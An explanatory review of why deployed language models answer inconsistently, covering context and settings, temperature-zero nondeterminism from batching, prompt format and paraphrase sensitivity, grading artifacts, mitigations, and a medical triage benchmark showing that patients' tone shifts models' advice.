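# How prompts, retrieval, context length and interfaces make deployed language models inconsistent

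## What a deployed model receives and what counts as instability

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. When an organisation puts one into service, in a chatbot or a hospital's symptom checker, the model receives more than the question a person types. It is also given standing instructions, documents that the surrounding software has looked up and earlier parts of the conversation, and it runs under settings that the person did not choose. Contextual instability occurs when changing any of these changes the model's answer, even though the correct answer should stay the same. Much of the evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can compare the model's answers with physicians' judgments, but the same mechanisms apply in other fields.

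"Contextual instability" is a descriptive label; the literature has no settled term. *The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026) uses "context-induced instability" for answers that turn from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, when unrelated text precedes a question. *Dissecting Non-Determinism in Large Language Models* (ICLR Blogposts), a machine-learning conference essay, uses "prompt brittleness" for large changes in performance after small changes in wording, format or position. *Beyond Confidence* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures "contextual stability" by how far the numbers inside a model could be disturbed before its prediction of the next word shifts appreciably. Figures from these works cannot be compared without checking what each one measures.

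### One request from question to answer

Suppose a hospital group runs an assistant on its website, using a model it rents from an AI company (the provider). A visitor types, "My father is 71 and his left calf has been swollen since yesterday. Does he need to see someone today?"

The hospital's software adds other text to this before passing it on. It first adds a system prompt, the standing instructions that the provider or the hospital places before the user's message, which might cover tone, forbidden subjects and when to recommend an ambulance. The software may then search the hospital's leaflets and paste in passages that seem relevant, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). It also includes earlier turns of the conversation and the results of any tools, such as an appointment calendar.

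All of this text together is the context. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from run to run, distinguishes the context from the system's state. The state is everything the system has available, while the context is the sequence that reaches the model in a particular call, which may hold only part of the state. The visitor's screen can therefore still show a remark that the model no longer receives. Anthropic's *Understanding the context window* describes chat interfaces that work on a "first in, first out" basis, dropping the oldest material as the conversation grows.

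Before a model processes the context, software splits it into tokens, the units of text the model takes in and produces. A token is often a word or part of a word. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can process at once. Anthropic's *Glossary* compares it to a "working memory", as distinct from the much larger body of text the company trained the model on. Windows have become very large. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* lists a window of one million tokens for both models.

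The model then produces its answer one token at a time. For each position it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. If z<sub>i</sub> is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of that token is

p<sub>i</sub> = exp(z<sub>i</sub> / T) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(z<sub>j</sub> / T),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Temperature is thus a setting that controls how evenly the probability spreads. Hydari and Iqbal work through a toy case with four candidate tokens whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At a temperature of 1 the leading candidate has a probability of 63.7%. At 0.5 it has 86.9%, and at 2 only 45.3%. The software usually draws the next token at random according to these probabilities. At temperature zero the formula would require division by zero, so most software treats zero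 as an instruction to take the highest-scoring token every time, which engineers call greedy decoding.

Many current models generate intermediate text before they answer, and a newer setting, reasoning effort, controls how much. OpenAI's guide to its reasoning models lists levels from "none" to "max", though the available levels and the default depend on the model. The intermediate text can take from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. Developers using OpenAI's API cannot see these tokens, but the tokens still take up room in the context window, and a response can run out of room before any visible text appears.

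Developers are losing control over temperature. Anthropic tells them in its migration guide to leave it out of requests to Claude Fable 5.2. *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a user-compiled table on OpenAI's forum, shows that OpenAI's reasoning models of the GPT-5 period generally don't accept sampling settings such as temperature either. Developers therefore can't follow the old advice to set the temperature to zero for repeatable answers on many of these models.

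The hospital's software may check the model's text, shorten it or attach a warning before the visitor sees it. It may also have sent the question to a different model. Fable 5.2 runs behind safety classifiers, which are programs that screen requests, and a developer can have any request the classifiers decline sent automatically to an older Claude model. The visitor can't tell which model answered unless the website displays its name.

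| Part of the request | Who usually controls it | Whether the user can see it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The provider and the deploying organisation | Usually not |
| User's message | The user | Yes |
| Retrieved passages | The deploying organisation, through its documents and search settings | Sometimes, as citations |
| Earlier turns | The user and the model produce them; the software selects which to send again | The text, but not the selection |
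| Temperature and reasoning effort | The deploying organisation, within the provider's limits and defaults | Rarely |
| Model version | The deploying organisation chooses; the provider updates and retires | Sometimes, as a product name |
| Servers and their load | The provider, or the organisation if it runs its own | No |
| Displayed answer | The deploying organisation's software | Yes |

### Three causes of a different answer

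The visitor might ask about the swollen calf on Monday and be told that the father should see a doctor that day. On Tuesday the visitor might type the same words and be told that it is safe to wait a week. At least three different things could have caused the change.

One possible cause is sampling variation, where the model received an identical context both times but the outputs differed because of the random draw of tokens or the serving hardware and software. Another is a change of context. Someone at the hospital may have edited a leaflet, or Monday's conversation may still have been in the context on Tuesday. Hydari and Iqbal point out that such a case is not a repeat of the same model call, even if the typed question looks identical. Finally, the hospital or the provider may have changed the model.

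Changing models can also change the default settings. Claude Opus 5.5 defaults to medium effort, while Claude Fable 5.2 defaults to high. Anthropic warns that after a switch from Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2, an unchanged request that doesn't specify effort will run one level higher. No error message appears, so the developer will notice only differences in cost, speed and results.

Contextual instability is a change in a model's answer caused by new context that gave no reason for a different answer, or by a change of settings on the same model. It does not include changes caused by replacing the model, which are a matter of version control, or chance differences between runs. Neither the visitor nor a researcher can tell from the two answers alone which of these occurred. That requires a record of the full context, settings and model version for each call, and even with a complete record, the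 sampling variation still has to be measured.

### Why temperature zero does not guarantee identical answers

Greedy decoding removes the random draw, but in practice some variation remains because of how computers add numbers.

Computers usually store fractional numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a limited number of digits, and the rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published under Horace He's name in September 2025, gives an extreme example. A computer evaluates (0.1 + 10<sup>20</sup>) − 10<sup>20</sup> as 0, because rounding discards the 0.1, but it evaluates 0.1 + (10<sup>20</sup> − 10<sup>20</sup>) as 0.1. A language model performs a huge number of additions for every token, so a different order can alter the last digits of the scores.

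Thinking Machines Lab argues that the order of addition differs between identical requests mainly because of batching. To use the hardware efficiently, a server processes several users' requests together, and the size of the batch rises and falls with the load. The low-level routines that do the arithmetic, called kernels, split up their sums differently for different batch sizes. *LLM-42* (2026) later traces the same chain from batch size to order of addition to output. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service, although nothing in their messages leaks into it. A common alternative explanation is that many processor cores work in parallel and their results are added in whatever order they finish. The lab argues that this is mostly wrong for deployed language models. In its test, multiplying the same two matrices on a graphics processor a thousand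 times gave exactly the same result each time.

To measure this variation, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature zero and received 80 different texts. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the company substituted kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. The substitution slows the model down. In a separate test on a smaller model, a job that took 26 seconds with standard software took 42 seconds with the faster of two repeatable versions. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports building the method into SGLang, a widely used program for serving models.

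The experiment shows that identical inputs at temperature zero can produce different outputs. The eighty different texts do not amount to eighty different answers. Queens is in New York City, so neither version would mislead a reader. The experiment does not establish how often such differences matter, which depends on where in the text they occur.

In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) measured how batching affects a model's choice of tokens, though only for small open models. For 32,640 next-token decisions by a model with half a billion parameters, they compared its first choice when it processed a text alone with its first choice when the same text was in a batch of 32. The choice changed in 62 cases, or 0.19%. In every one of these cases the two leading tokens were nearly tied, with scores within 0.05 of each other, which was true of only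 4.3% of all decisions.

A rate of 0.19% can still change many long answers, because each answer contains many decisions and each token becomes part of the context for the next. On a set of school mathematics problems, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that 53.8% of the generated texts differed somewhere between the two batch sizes. They reduced this to 38.1% by rewarding the model during training for wider gaps between its two highest scores, but accuracy fell by 1.3 to 2.9 points. For one model, the effect of batch size also depended on text length. Its results did not depend on batch size with texts of exactly 512 tokens, but at 384 tokens about half of its decisions showed some numerical disturbance in batches of 8 or 16. Testing only at 512 tokens would therefore have made the service look perfectly repeatable.

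At temperatures above zero, the two sources combine. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) describes how the rounding differences change the token probabilities, so the random draw uses slightly different odds on each run. Fixing the random seed, the number that determines the sequence of draws, therefore doesn't guarantee identical outputs either.

### Why a test needs an unchanged baseline

Sampling variation can look like an effect of the prompt. If a model answers a question correctly 70% of the time and each run is independent, two runs with nothing changed between them will disagree on correctness 42% of the time. The chance that the first answer is right and the second wrong is 0.7 × 0.3, or 21%, and the reverse order has the same chance. For a model that is right with probability p, the disagreement rate is 2p(1 − p), which is 18% at p = 0.9 and reaches its maximum of 50% at p = 0.5.

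Suppose a tester asks each of 100 such questions once in the original wording and once reworded. About 42 results will flip even if the rewording has no effect. If the rewording lowers the chance of a correct answer from 70% to 60%, the expected number of flips rises only to 46 (0.7 × 0.4 plus 0.3 × 0.6, times 100). A tester who counts flips from single runs can therefore hardly distinguish a harmless rewording from one that lowers accuracy by ten percentage points.

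The remedy is to run the unchanged and changed prompts many times each and compare the two rates, though some noise remains. With 20 runs of each version and no true effect, the observed rates for our 70% question would still differ by nearly 12 percentage points on average. Averaging the signed differences over many questions cancels chance gains and losses, but a tester who wants to catch changes in both directions must average the absolute differences, where chance variation always adds to the total. A model that ignored the added text completely would therefore still appear unstable.

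Zhang and colleagues call this the noise floor and correct for it. They sampled each question 20 times without any added text and 20 times with it. They then drew repeatedly from the runs without added text to simulate an experiment in which the added text had no effect. They subtracted the apparent instability in that simulation from their results for both the average change (INS) and the fall among the worst-affected questions (WTD). Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty used a simpler check for their simpler setting. They ran every text alone twice before trying it in a batch, and the two runs never differed. They describe this control as "not optional", and the same holds for any claim that a change of prompt changed an answer. A study that compares a single run of each prompt measures the prompt effect and the sampling variation together and cannot separate them.

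### Instability and proper sensitivity

A model should change its answer when new wording describes a different case. If the visitor had written that both of the father's ankles swell every evening and have done so for years, the advice should be less urgent, because sudden swelling in one leg can be a sign of a blood clot, while long-standing swelling in both legs usually has other causes. If the visitor only writes "dad" for "my father", or adds that parking at the hospital is expensive, the case is the same, and advice that shifts from "today" to "next week" is a fault.

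Competent people could disagree about wordings that fall between these. "His calf is a bit swollen, probably nothing" describes the same leg but also conveys how severe the swelling seems to someone who can see it. A physician might reasonably give that some weight, or discount it and ask the same questions as before. Researchers who reword a patient's message therefore need someone with the right expertise to decide, preferably before any model runs, whether the correct answer has changed. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem in their main experiment by adding strings of random letters, which cannot be evidence about anything. This made the test less realistic, since patients do not write that way. The researchers also tried adding ordinary web pages and unrelated earlier conversation.

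To count as instability, the change also has to matter. Hydari and Iqbal distinguish variation in the surface of a text from variation in the action that follows. For the visitor, "see a doctor today" and "arrange a same-day appointment" lead to the same action. A change can count as instability even if it does no harm. If the remark about parking turned bad advice into good, nothing in the remark justified the improvement, and another irrelevant sentence could undo it.

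An assistant that told every visitor to see a doctor today would pass any test made up only of irrelevant changes, as would one that gave the same wrong advice however the visitor phrased the question. A fair test must also include changes that should alter the answer, such as the ankles having been swollen for years, and count an unchanged answer as a failure.

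## How the wording and layout of instructions change results

The simplest irrelevant change is to the layout. When the hospital's software passes on the visitor's question about the swollen calf, it usually places it in a template, a fixed text with a gap for the visitor's words. The template might have "Question:" before the gap and "Answer:" after it. Replacing the colons with dashes wouldn't change a physician's advice. Prompt robustness is the degree to which a model's answers also stay the same under such changes, and experiments since 2023 have found striking failures. Researchers disagree about how many of these failures come from the models and how many from the way the experiments graded the answers.

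### Layout and paraphrase in older models

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, built a tool called FormatSpread to measure the effect of layout alone. It keeps a template's words the same but varies the separators after labels such as "Passage", the spacing between fields, the capitalization and the numbering style. For example, "Passage: … Answer: …" might become "PASSAGE - … ANSWER - …". The spread is the model's accuracy with the best format minus its accuracy with the worst.

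Testing every format on every question would take too much computation, so FormatSpread concentrates on those likely to be the best or worst. It keeps a range of plausible accuracies for each format, based on the format's answers so far. In each round it draws one value at random from every format's range, tests the format with the highest draw on a small batch of new questions, and updates that format's range. It spends half its budget looking for the best format this way, then looks for the worst by testing the format with the lowest draw. With 320 formats and a budget of 51,200 answers, this method came within one accuracy point of the true gap between the best and worst formats, compared with four points when the same budget was divided evenly among the formats.

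Across 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, the median spread in accuracy over only ten random formats was 7.5 points. The spread reached 76 points on LLaMA-2-13B, an open model Meta released in 2023. GPT-3.5, which powered the early ChatGPT, had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56 over 320 formats. In one task, identifying the type of stereotype in a passage, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Random guessing among the four types would score about 25%, so the format with colons evidently biased the model towards wrong answers.

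Developers could not fix this by learning which formats are good, because a format's effect depended on the model. When one of the two larger LLaMA-2 models beat the other by at least two points under one format, another format reversed the order by at least as much 14% of the time. Improving a format through small changes did not work either. Sclar and colleagues tested chains of three formats, each one small change from the last, and accuracy rose or fell steadily along about a third of them, the share expected by chance.

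The gap in accuracy between the best and worst formats can only grow as a search covers more formats, so it indicates how badly an unlucky choice could turn out. A typical change had a much smaller effect, and a single small change in format moved accuracy by five points or more in 11% of cases.

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, changed the words as well. They had GPT-3.5 paraphrase the instructions for 25 tasks and removed the faulty paraphrases by hand, which left around 200 per task. Many paraphrases changed which model looked best. On one task, T0pp ranked first of eleven models with one wording and ninth with another. For 15 of the 25 tasks, they found two paraphrases that produced mostly opposite rankings of the models. In a simple word-writing task, replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the accuracy of Flan-T5-large by 28 points on average and raised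 that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46.

Chance probably contributed to the most extreme examples. Each paraphrase was tested on only 100 questions, which gives a standard error of five percentage points for a model that is right half the time, and luck will account for some of the highest and lowest scores among hundreds of paraphrases. But the differences between paraphrases were statistically significant in 21 of the 25 tasks, so chance does not explain the general pattern.

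Mizrahi and colleagues concluded that a single score is not enough and that the right way to summarize a model's scores across prompts depends on how the summary will be used. A developer who will write one template and keep it needs the model's highest score across many prompts, checked on fresh questions. A company describing a model to the public should report the average. For a product with many uses, Mizrahi and colleagues multiply the highest score by one minus the gap between the highest and average scores. On a rhyming task, Falcon-7B scored 0.74 with its best prompt but 0.17 on average, so its combined score is 0.74 × (1 − 0.57), or about 0.32.

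### Whether better prompts are also more stable

*Beyond Prompt Engineering* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, August 2026) reported a much larger analysis, based on 12,000 instructions from a public collection that includes coding, mathematics and creative writing. Google's Gemini-2.5-flash rewrote each instruction ten times, twice in each of five ways: with new sentence structure, unrelated background information, a different tone, vaguer phrasing or typing errors. Alibaba's Qwen-plus answered all 132,000 prompts, including the originals, and xAI's Grok-4-fast graded each answer from 1 to 100.

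For each instruction, Xie and colleagues calculated the mean and the standard deviation of the eleven scores. The two moved in opposite directions, along the line

mean score = 93.6 − 1.083 × standard deviation,

which accounted for 70% of the differences in mean score. They call this a "scaling law" and describe it as showing that prompts with higher average scores are also more stable. Strictly, each point on the line is a task in eleven wordings. The result therefore says that wording matters less on tasks the model does well. It does not follow that a developer who finds a higher-scoring wording for a given task will also have found a more stable one.

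A ceiling effect could produce much of this pattern. The line reaches zero variation at a score of 93.6, which suggests that the judge rarely gave scores far above that level. If good answers cluster just below a ceiling and rewording can only lower their scores, each drop reduces the mean and increases the variation. Suppose five of the eleven versions score 94 and the other six score 74. The mean is then 83.1 and the standard deviation about 10. If the six score 84 instead, the mean is 88.5 and the standard deviation about 5. For those standard deviations, the published line predicts means of 82.8 and 88.2, so the invented scores fall almost exactly on it. Other splits would give other slopes, and the example shows only that a ceiling is enough to create such a line. The effect would have to come mostly from the judge rarely using the top few points, because a limit of 100 would still allow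 scores with a mean of 80 to have a standard deviation of nearly 40.

Testing harder tasks would help settle this, because pass-or-fail results also vary little when a model nearly always fails. If tasks with very low mean scores were also stable, the supposed law would hold for little more than the upper part of the scale.

The grading probably added some variation too, because Grok-4-fast saw all eleven answers together and was told to use the full range of scores and to separate answers that differed only subtly. The vaguer versions of the prompt, which add phrases such as "if applicable", arguably change the task slightly, so some of the variation may be an appropriate response to that change. Each prompt also received only one answer, so the results include sampling variation.

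Xie and colleagues then tried to stabilise prompts directly, using software that rewrote them with more technical vocabulary and explicit directions, such as a request for a step-by-step derivation. In coding, the mean score rose from 77.2 to 83.2 and the standard deviation fell from 13.0 to 7.7. In health questions, the standard deviation fell from 8.7 to 4.3, but the mean also fell, from 83.5 to 81.5, and creative writing scores dropped by more than six points. Scores can therefore become more consistent while their average falls, which is hard to reconcile with a general law linking stability and quality. Part of the gain also comes from narrowing the task. One rewritten prompt turned a request to sort a list into a request to use a particular sorting method, which leaves less room for the answers to vary.

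### The objection that grading creates the sensitivity

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that researchers have blamed models for a weakness in the grading. Many experiments grade answers by rigid rules. One method looks for an exact string, so it marks "the second option" wrong when the answer key lists "B". Another compares only the probabilities the model gives to "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next piece of text. If a template leads the model to begin with "The correct answer is", all four letters may have tiny probabilities, and the ranking of those probabilities may reveal little about which option the model would choose.

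The older results used both methods. Sclar and colleagues compared probabilities for most models and matched the start of the answer for GPT-3.5. The choice of method affected their findings. Small format changes moved accuracy by at least five points in 24% of cases with string matching, compared with 11% with probabilities.

To test whether rigid grading exaggerates the effect of prompt wording, Hua and colleagues gave seven models questions from six benchmarks in twelve templates each. They graded the answers once by the usual rigid rules and once with a model judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which compared the meaning of each response with the correct answer to the question. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under the rigid rules. Using the judge reduced the standard deviation from 28 points to half a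 point. Model rankings also became more stable. A second judge gave nearly the same results, and the judges' decisions closely matched those of human graders.

The table gives the average correlation between model rankings under different templates, where 1 means identical rankings. The last column comes from human graders, who checked one model's answers to 50 questions per benchmark in all twelve templates.

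| Benchmark | Ranking agreement, rigid rules | Ranking agreement, model judge | Questions with the same correctness in all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
| SimpleQA | Not available | 0.81 | 88% |

Results on MATH support the objection in a different way. The benchmark's rule-based grader already recognises equivalent formulas, and it produced rankings as stable as the judge's. Flexible grading seems to matter more than having a language model do the grading. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) provides similar evidence by scoring each multiple-choice option by its most probable paraphrase instead of one fixed wording. This reduced the performance gaps under study by 1.5 to 2.5 points on ARC.

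The objection holds for the largest spreads, but the last column still shows a substantial effect. Across all six benchmarks, human graders who ignored format gave only 73% of questions the same mark in every template. The other 27% were answered correctly in some templates and incorrectly in others. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, that happened to almost half. Hua and colleagues take the 73% as evidence that templates have little effect, which is reasonable for comparing average scores, but the hospital's visitor gets only one answer to one question. The experiment never repeated a run with the same template, so some of the 27% may reflect the numerical variation that persists at temperature zero.

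Averages can stay still while individual answers change because gains and losses cancel. Gemma-2's average on ARC-Challenge varied by half a point, yet 14% of the sampled questions changed correctness somewhere among the twelve templates. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis from the University of Potsdam, offers a way to measure this. The global span is the gap between the best and worst template after averaging over all questions. The local span is the gap between the best and worst template for each question separately, averaged afterwards. The share of sensitivity that a comparison of templates misses is

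1 − global span / local span.

If a model answers only the first of two questions correctly with one wording and only the second with another, both wordings score 50%. The global span (the difference between the overall scores) is 0, while the local span (the average difference on each question) is 1, so comparing overall scores misses all of the variation. In Sadrieh's tests on four open models, it missed 54% on average. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) likewise starts from each question's chance of success across its wordings rather than each prompt's average.

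Rigid grading is also sometimes the right test. If a program checks the model's answer for the single word "urgent", it will miss an urgent patient whose case the model describes correctly in other words, even if a lenient grader would accept the answer.

### Evidence on models from 2026

There are few multi-prompt results for models released in 2026, and the large experiments above mostly used earlier ones. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports a small example with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. On a yes-or-no legal classification task, the model answered "yes" 98.7% of the time when given a standard prompt with solved examples. Only about half of the correct answers were "yes", so its accuracy could not have been much above 51%. With a simpler prompt, the share of "yes" answers fell to 45.5%. Lenient grading cannot explain the difference, because the model gave a clear answer in both cases. The same model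 did well on several legal tasks with more complicated rules, so the fault was specific to a combination of prompt and task.

*AlienBench* (Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen, 2026) tested ten models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and xAI's Grok 4.7, on describing an imaginary alien creature. It counted how many of the creature's ten features, such as the way it moves, differed from those of Earth animals. Each model answered six prompts 30 times each, and four different models ranked first on at least one prompt. Some prompts should produce different creatures, for instance because they specify a planet without light. But a separate check with paraphrases also found that scores were sensitive to wording, so the benchmark averages over several prompts. There is no correct number of differences from Earth animals, so these results show that wording still influences recent models, but not how often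 it makes them wrong.

### Adding examples to the prompt

The easiest remedy to try is few-shot prompting, which means putting a few solved examples before the question. The examples show the model what form an answer should take, so it depends less on the exact wording of the instruction. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) summarises earlier work in which examples could improve robustness and larger models were comparatively robust, though even strong models did much worse with their least favourable prompts.

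In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) found that adding four examples to the prompt raised the average score of Qwen3-8B from 0.434 to 0.660, and that of the much smaller Llama3.2-1B from 0.051 to 0.192. The score runs from 0 to 1 and measures overlap with the correct answer. These were base models, not yet trained to follow instructions, so much of the gain probably came from learning what to produce at all. Even with the examples, Qwen3-8B scored only 0.469 on its worst template. Adding more examples does not reliably reduce the spread in scores between prompt formats either. When Sclar and colleagues tested LLaMA-2-70B, a quarter of the tasks had a spread of at least 29 points with one example and at least 31 with five.

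Every example in a prompt takes up context and adds to the cost of every request. Examples can also make results worse, as they apparently did with GPT-5.4. A developer therefore has to test the prompt with and without them.

### Averaging over several prompts

A developer can phrase a question in several ways instead of searching for a single good wording. The software might rewrite the question five times, send each version to the model separately, and take the majority answer or average the probabilities the model gives each answer. Suppose the model answers a yes-or-no question correctly for 70% of wordings and its errors are independent. The majority of five answers is then right 83.7% of the time. Two majority votes, each using five new wordings, would disagree 27% of the time, compared with 42% for two single answers.

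A majority vote across wordings helps only where the model is usually right. If the model is right on 40% of wordings, a majority of five is right only 32% of the time, so voting makes the system more consistently wrong. Gains will usually be smaller than a calculation with independent errors suggests, because the same model produces all the answers.

Sadrieh's thesis describes an earlier method, Ask Me Anything, in which combining imperfect prompts outperformed a single hand-tuned one. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) tested averaging across up to 20 rephrasings of each instruction in models that control robots. The models' confidence generally matched their success rate more closely as the number of rephrasings grew. Five prompts need about five times the computation of one, and voting is harder to apply to a paragraph of medical advice than to a "yes" or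 "no" answer. Averaging does not change the model, so its sensitivity to wording returns if the developer stops averaging.

### Training for invariance

Training a model on the same tasks in many wordings can make the model itself less sensitive to wording. Sadrieh and Štefánik found that this raised Llama3.2-1B's score on its worst prompt template from 0.210 to 0.363 when each training batch used only one wording. Two more elaborate methods, which also rewarded the model for treating equivalent prompts alike, mostly did no better. They made the model treat equivalent prompts more alike during training, but the effect did not carry over to new tasks.

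Sadrieh's thesis examines why mixed wordings interfere with each other. During training, software calculates a gradient, a list of small adjustments to the model's internal numbers that would improve its answers. In a 1-billion-parameter model, at least two wordings of the same examples produced adjustments in opposite directions for 57% of those numbers. Ordinary training averages the adjustments from different wordings, which cancels out about a fifth of their size.

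The proposed method, Prompt-TIES, calculates a separate gradient for each wording and discards the smallest 20% of its entries. For each model parameter, it then checks whether the positive or negative adjustments have the larger total, and averages only the adjustments with that sign. If three wordings produce adjustments of +0.6, +0.3 and −0.3, ordinary averaging gives +0.2, while Prompt-TIES drops the negative value and gives +0.45.

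On two small models, with at most about a billion parameters, this roughly halved the variation between wordings of the same question, counting only questions the model could answer in at least one wording. Average accuracy rose on one model and fell somewhat on the other. On two models with 8 billion parameters, the advantage disappeared. Sadrieh trained those with LoRA, which needs fewer computing resources because it trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed, and suggests that the merging step does not suit it. It is unknown whether the method would work on a large model if all its parameters were trained.

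The method also needs enough memory to hold a separate gradient for every wording, and only someone with access to the model's weights can run it, which rules out most organisations that rent a model. However, this extra work is done only once, not for each request. Under every training method in the thesis, the gap between the best and worst template was still between 34% and 57% of average performance. Consistent answers were also not always correct. Sadrieh examined six especially unstable examples by hand, and the model trained with Prompt-TIES gave the same answer in every wording for four of them, but one of those four answers was wrong.

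## How a patient's wording changes triage advice

A developer can pick a good template and keep it, but can't control how patients write. One visitor to the hospital's website might write that their father's calf is "really very swollen", and another that it is "maybe a bit swollen, I think". If the two legs look the same, a physician who examined both men would give the same advice, but a model has only the messages. Its task is triage, which means deciding how urgently someone needs care and what kind they need. If physicians who read the same messages give the same advice for both wordings and the model does not, the difference in wording probably didn't justify different advice.

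### How the *Sense and Sensitivity* benchmark works

Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, collected 1,954 medical cases and prepared up to five versions of each, for a total of 6,232 scenarios. The cases include posts from a medical forum on Reddit, messages from cancer patients with a summary of their records, and scenarios from medical exams and teaching collections. Five models answered three yes-or-no questions about every scenario: whether the patient should manage the problem at home; whether the patient should come to a clinic, urgent care or an emergency department; and whether the patient needs a test, referral or other medical resource. More than one answer can be yes, since a patient with a sore joint may treat it at home and still book an appointment. Each model answered three times, and the majority answer counted. The models gave 226,191 responses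 in all.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote the altered versions. Two changed or removed the patient's gender, after the researchers had excluded cases with terms such as "pregnancy" or "prostate". The other two changed the tone. A "colourful" version added words like "really" and "very", and an "uncertain" version added "maybe" or "I think". The researchers changed the tone of only the forum posts and the cancer patients' messages, because the other cases were not written in a patient's voice.

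Ten physicians, with an average of 12 years' experience, supplied 7,356 annotations. Three of them read each version, and none saw two versions of the same case. Their majority vote on the original version counted as the correct answer for every version. The physicians read 2,454 of the scenarios, so the comparison between physicians and models covers about 40% of the benchmark.

One patient wrote about stomach pain with both diarrhoea and constipation, and guessed that a "somewhat spicy" lunch was "probably why". GPT-4o rewrote the message to sound less certain, so that the patient "might have" both symptoms and the lunch was "possibly spicy" and "could be contributing". For both versions, the physicians, by majority, recommended self-care and a visit but no tests. None of the five models recommended tests for the original, but all five did for the rewrite. The patient in the rewrite is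 less sure of the harmless explanation, which might be some reason to investigate, but evidently most of the physicians did not think it was enough.

Hedged wording can also lead models to recommend less care. Another patient had had difficulty and pain swallowing for a week and asked whether the treatment was the cause. In GPT-4o's rewrite, the patient had "some difficulty" and asked whether the treatment was "likely" to be the cause. The physicians wanted a visit and tests for both versions, but four of the five models dropped both recommendations after the rewrite.

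### Accuracy on the original and rewritten cases

On the original cases, GPT-4o agreed with the physicians' majority 91.7% of the time, averaged over the three questions, compared with 90.5% for individual physicians. The comparison somewhat favours the physicians, since each one's vote helped to set the correct answer. Both scores are less impressive than they look, because always giving the most common answer to each question would score about 84% or 85%. DeepSeek-R1-32B (78.1%) and Google's medical model MedGemma-27B (74.2%) scored below this baseline even on the original cases.

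Gourabathina and colleagues found that most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than physicians did, and that rewriting often made this worse. The size of the problem varied greatly between models. Balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on the "yes" cases and on the "no" cases, gives an idea of how much. Let t be the share of necessary visits that a model recommends and s the share of unnecessary visits that it correctly does not. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B had an accuracy of 89.5% on visits and a balanced accuracy of 0.686. If 85% of patients needed a visit, which fits the score for always giving the commonest answer, then

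0.85t + 0.15s = 0.895 and (t + s) / 2 = 0.686,

which gives t ≈ 0.98 and s ≈ 0.39. Llama would have sent about 60% of the patients who didn't need a visit to see someone. The same calculation gives about 10% for physicians and only 6% for GPT-4o. On the original cases, then, GPT-4o does not seem to have recommended too many visits, though the estimate depends on the assumed 85%.

Colourful wording lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 10.11 points and that of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B by 15.91. Physicians' accuracy on the same forum posts and cancer messages fell by about five points, about half of GPT-4o's drop. Some of the physicians' drop may come from how the researchers set the correct answers. Different physicians read the rewritten versions, and their votes weren't used to set those answers.

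### Cases where the physicians' advice stayed the same

A rewrite may accidentally change the medical meaning, so Gourabathina and colleagues repeated the analysis using only decisions for which the physicians' majority answer was the same before and after the rewrite. They recalculated the accuracy on the original versions of these cases so that both figures covered the same patients. The table gives the average change across the four kinds of rewrite, in percentage points.

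| | Physicians | GPT-4o | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | DeepSeek-R1-32B | MedGemma-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-care | +0.5 | −2.2 | −4.6 | −6.9 | −0.7 | −3.7 |
| Visit | +0.5 | −6.0 | −2.5 | −16.3 | −22.5 | −0.2 |
| Tests and referrals | +1.4 | −2.6 | −3.4 | −15.6 | −19.5 | +0.1 |
| All three | +0.8 | −3.6 | −3.5 | −13.0 | −14.2 | −1.3 |

The paper's summary lists DeepSeek's change on visits as −12.5, but its detailed results give −22.5, which fits the published overall average of −14.2.

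The control is good evidence about the models, because GPT-4o still lost 5.4 points under colourful tone on cases where most physicians saw no reason to change their advice. The physicians' own change of +0.8 points doesn't show that physicians are consistent. A decision stayed in the analysis only if at least two of the three physicians who read the rewrite agreed with the original majority, which left almost no chance of a large fall in the physicians' score.

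In the full data, the physicians' majority answer changed on 9% to 27% of decisions, depending on the rewrite and the question. Much of this could be ordinary disagreement between doctors. If each physician has an 85% chance of giving the usual answer, two panels of three reading the same text will reach different majorities on 11% of decisions. A second panel reading the original versions would have measured this disagreement directly.

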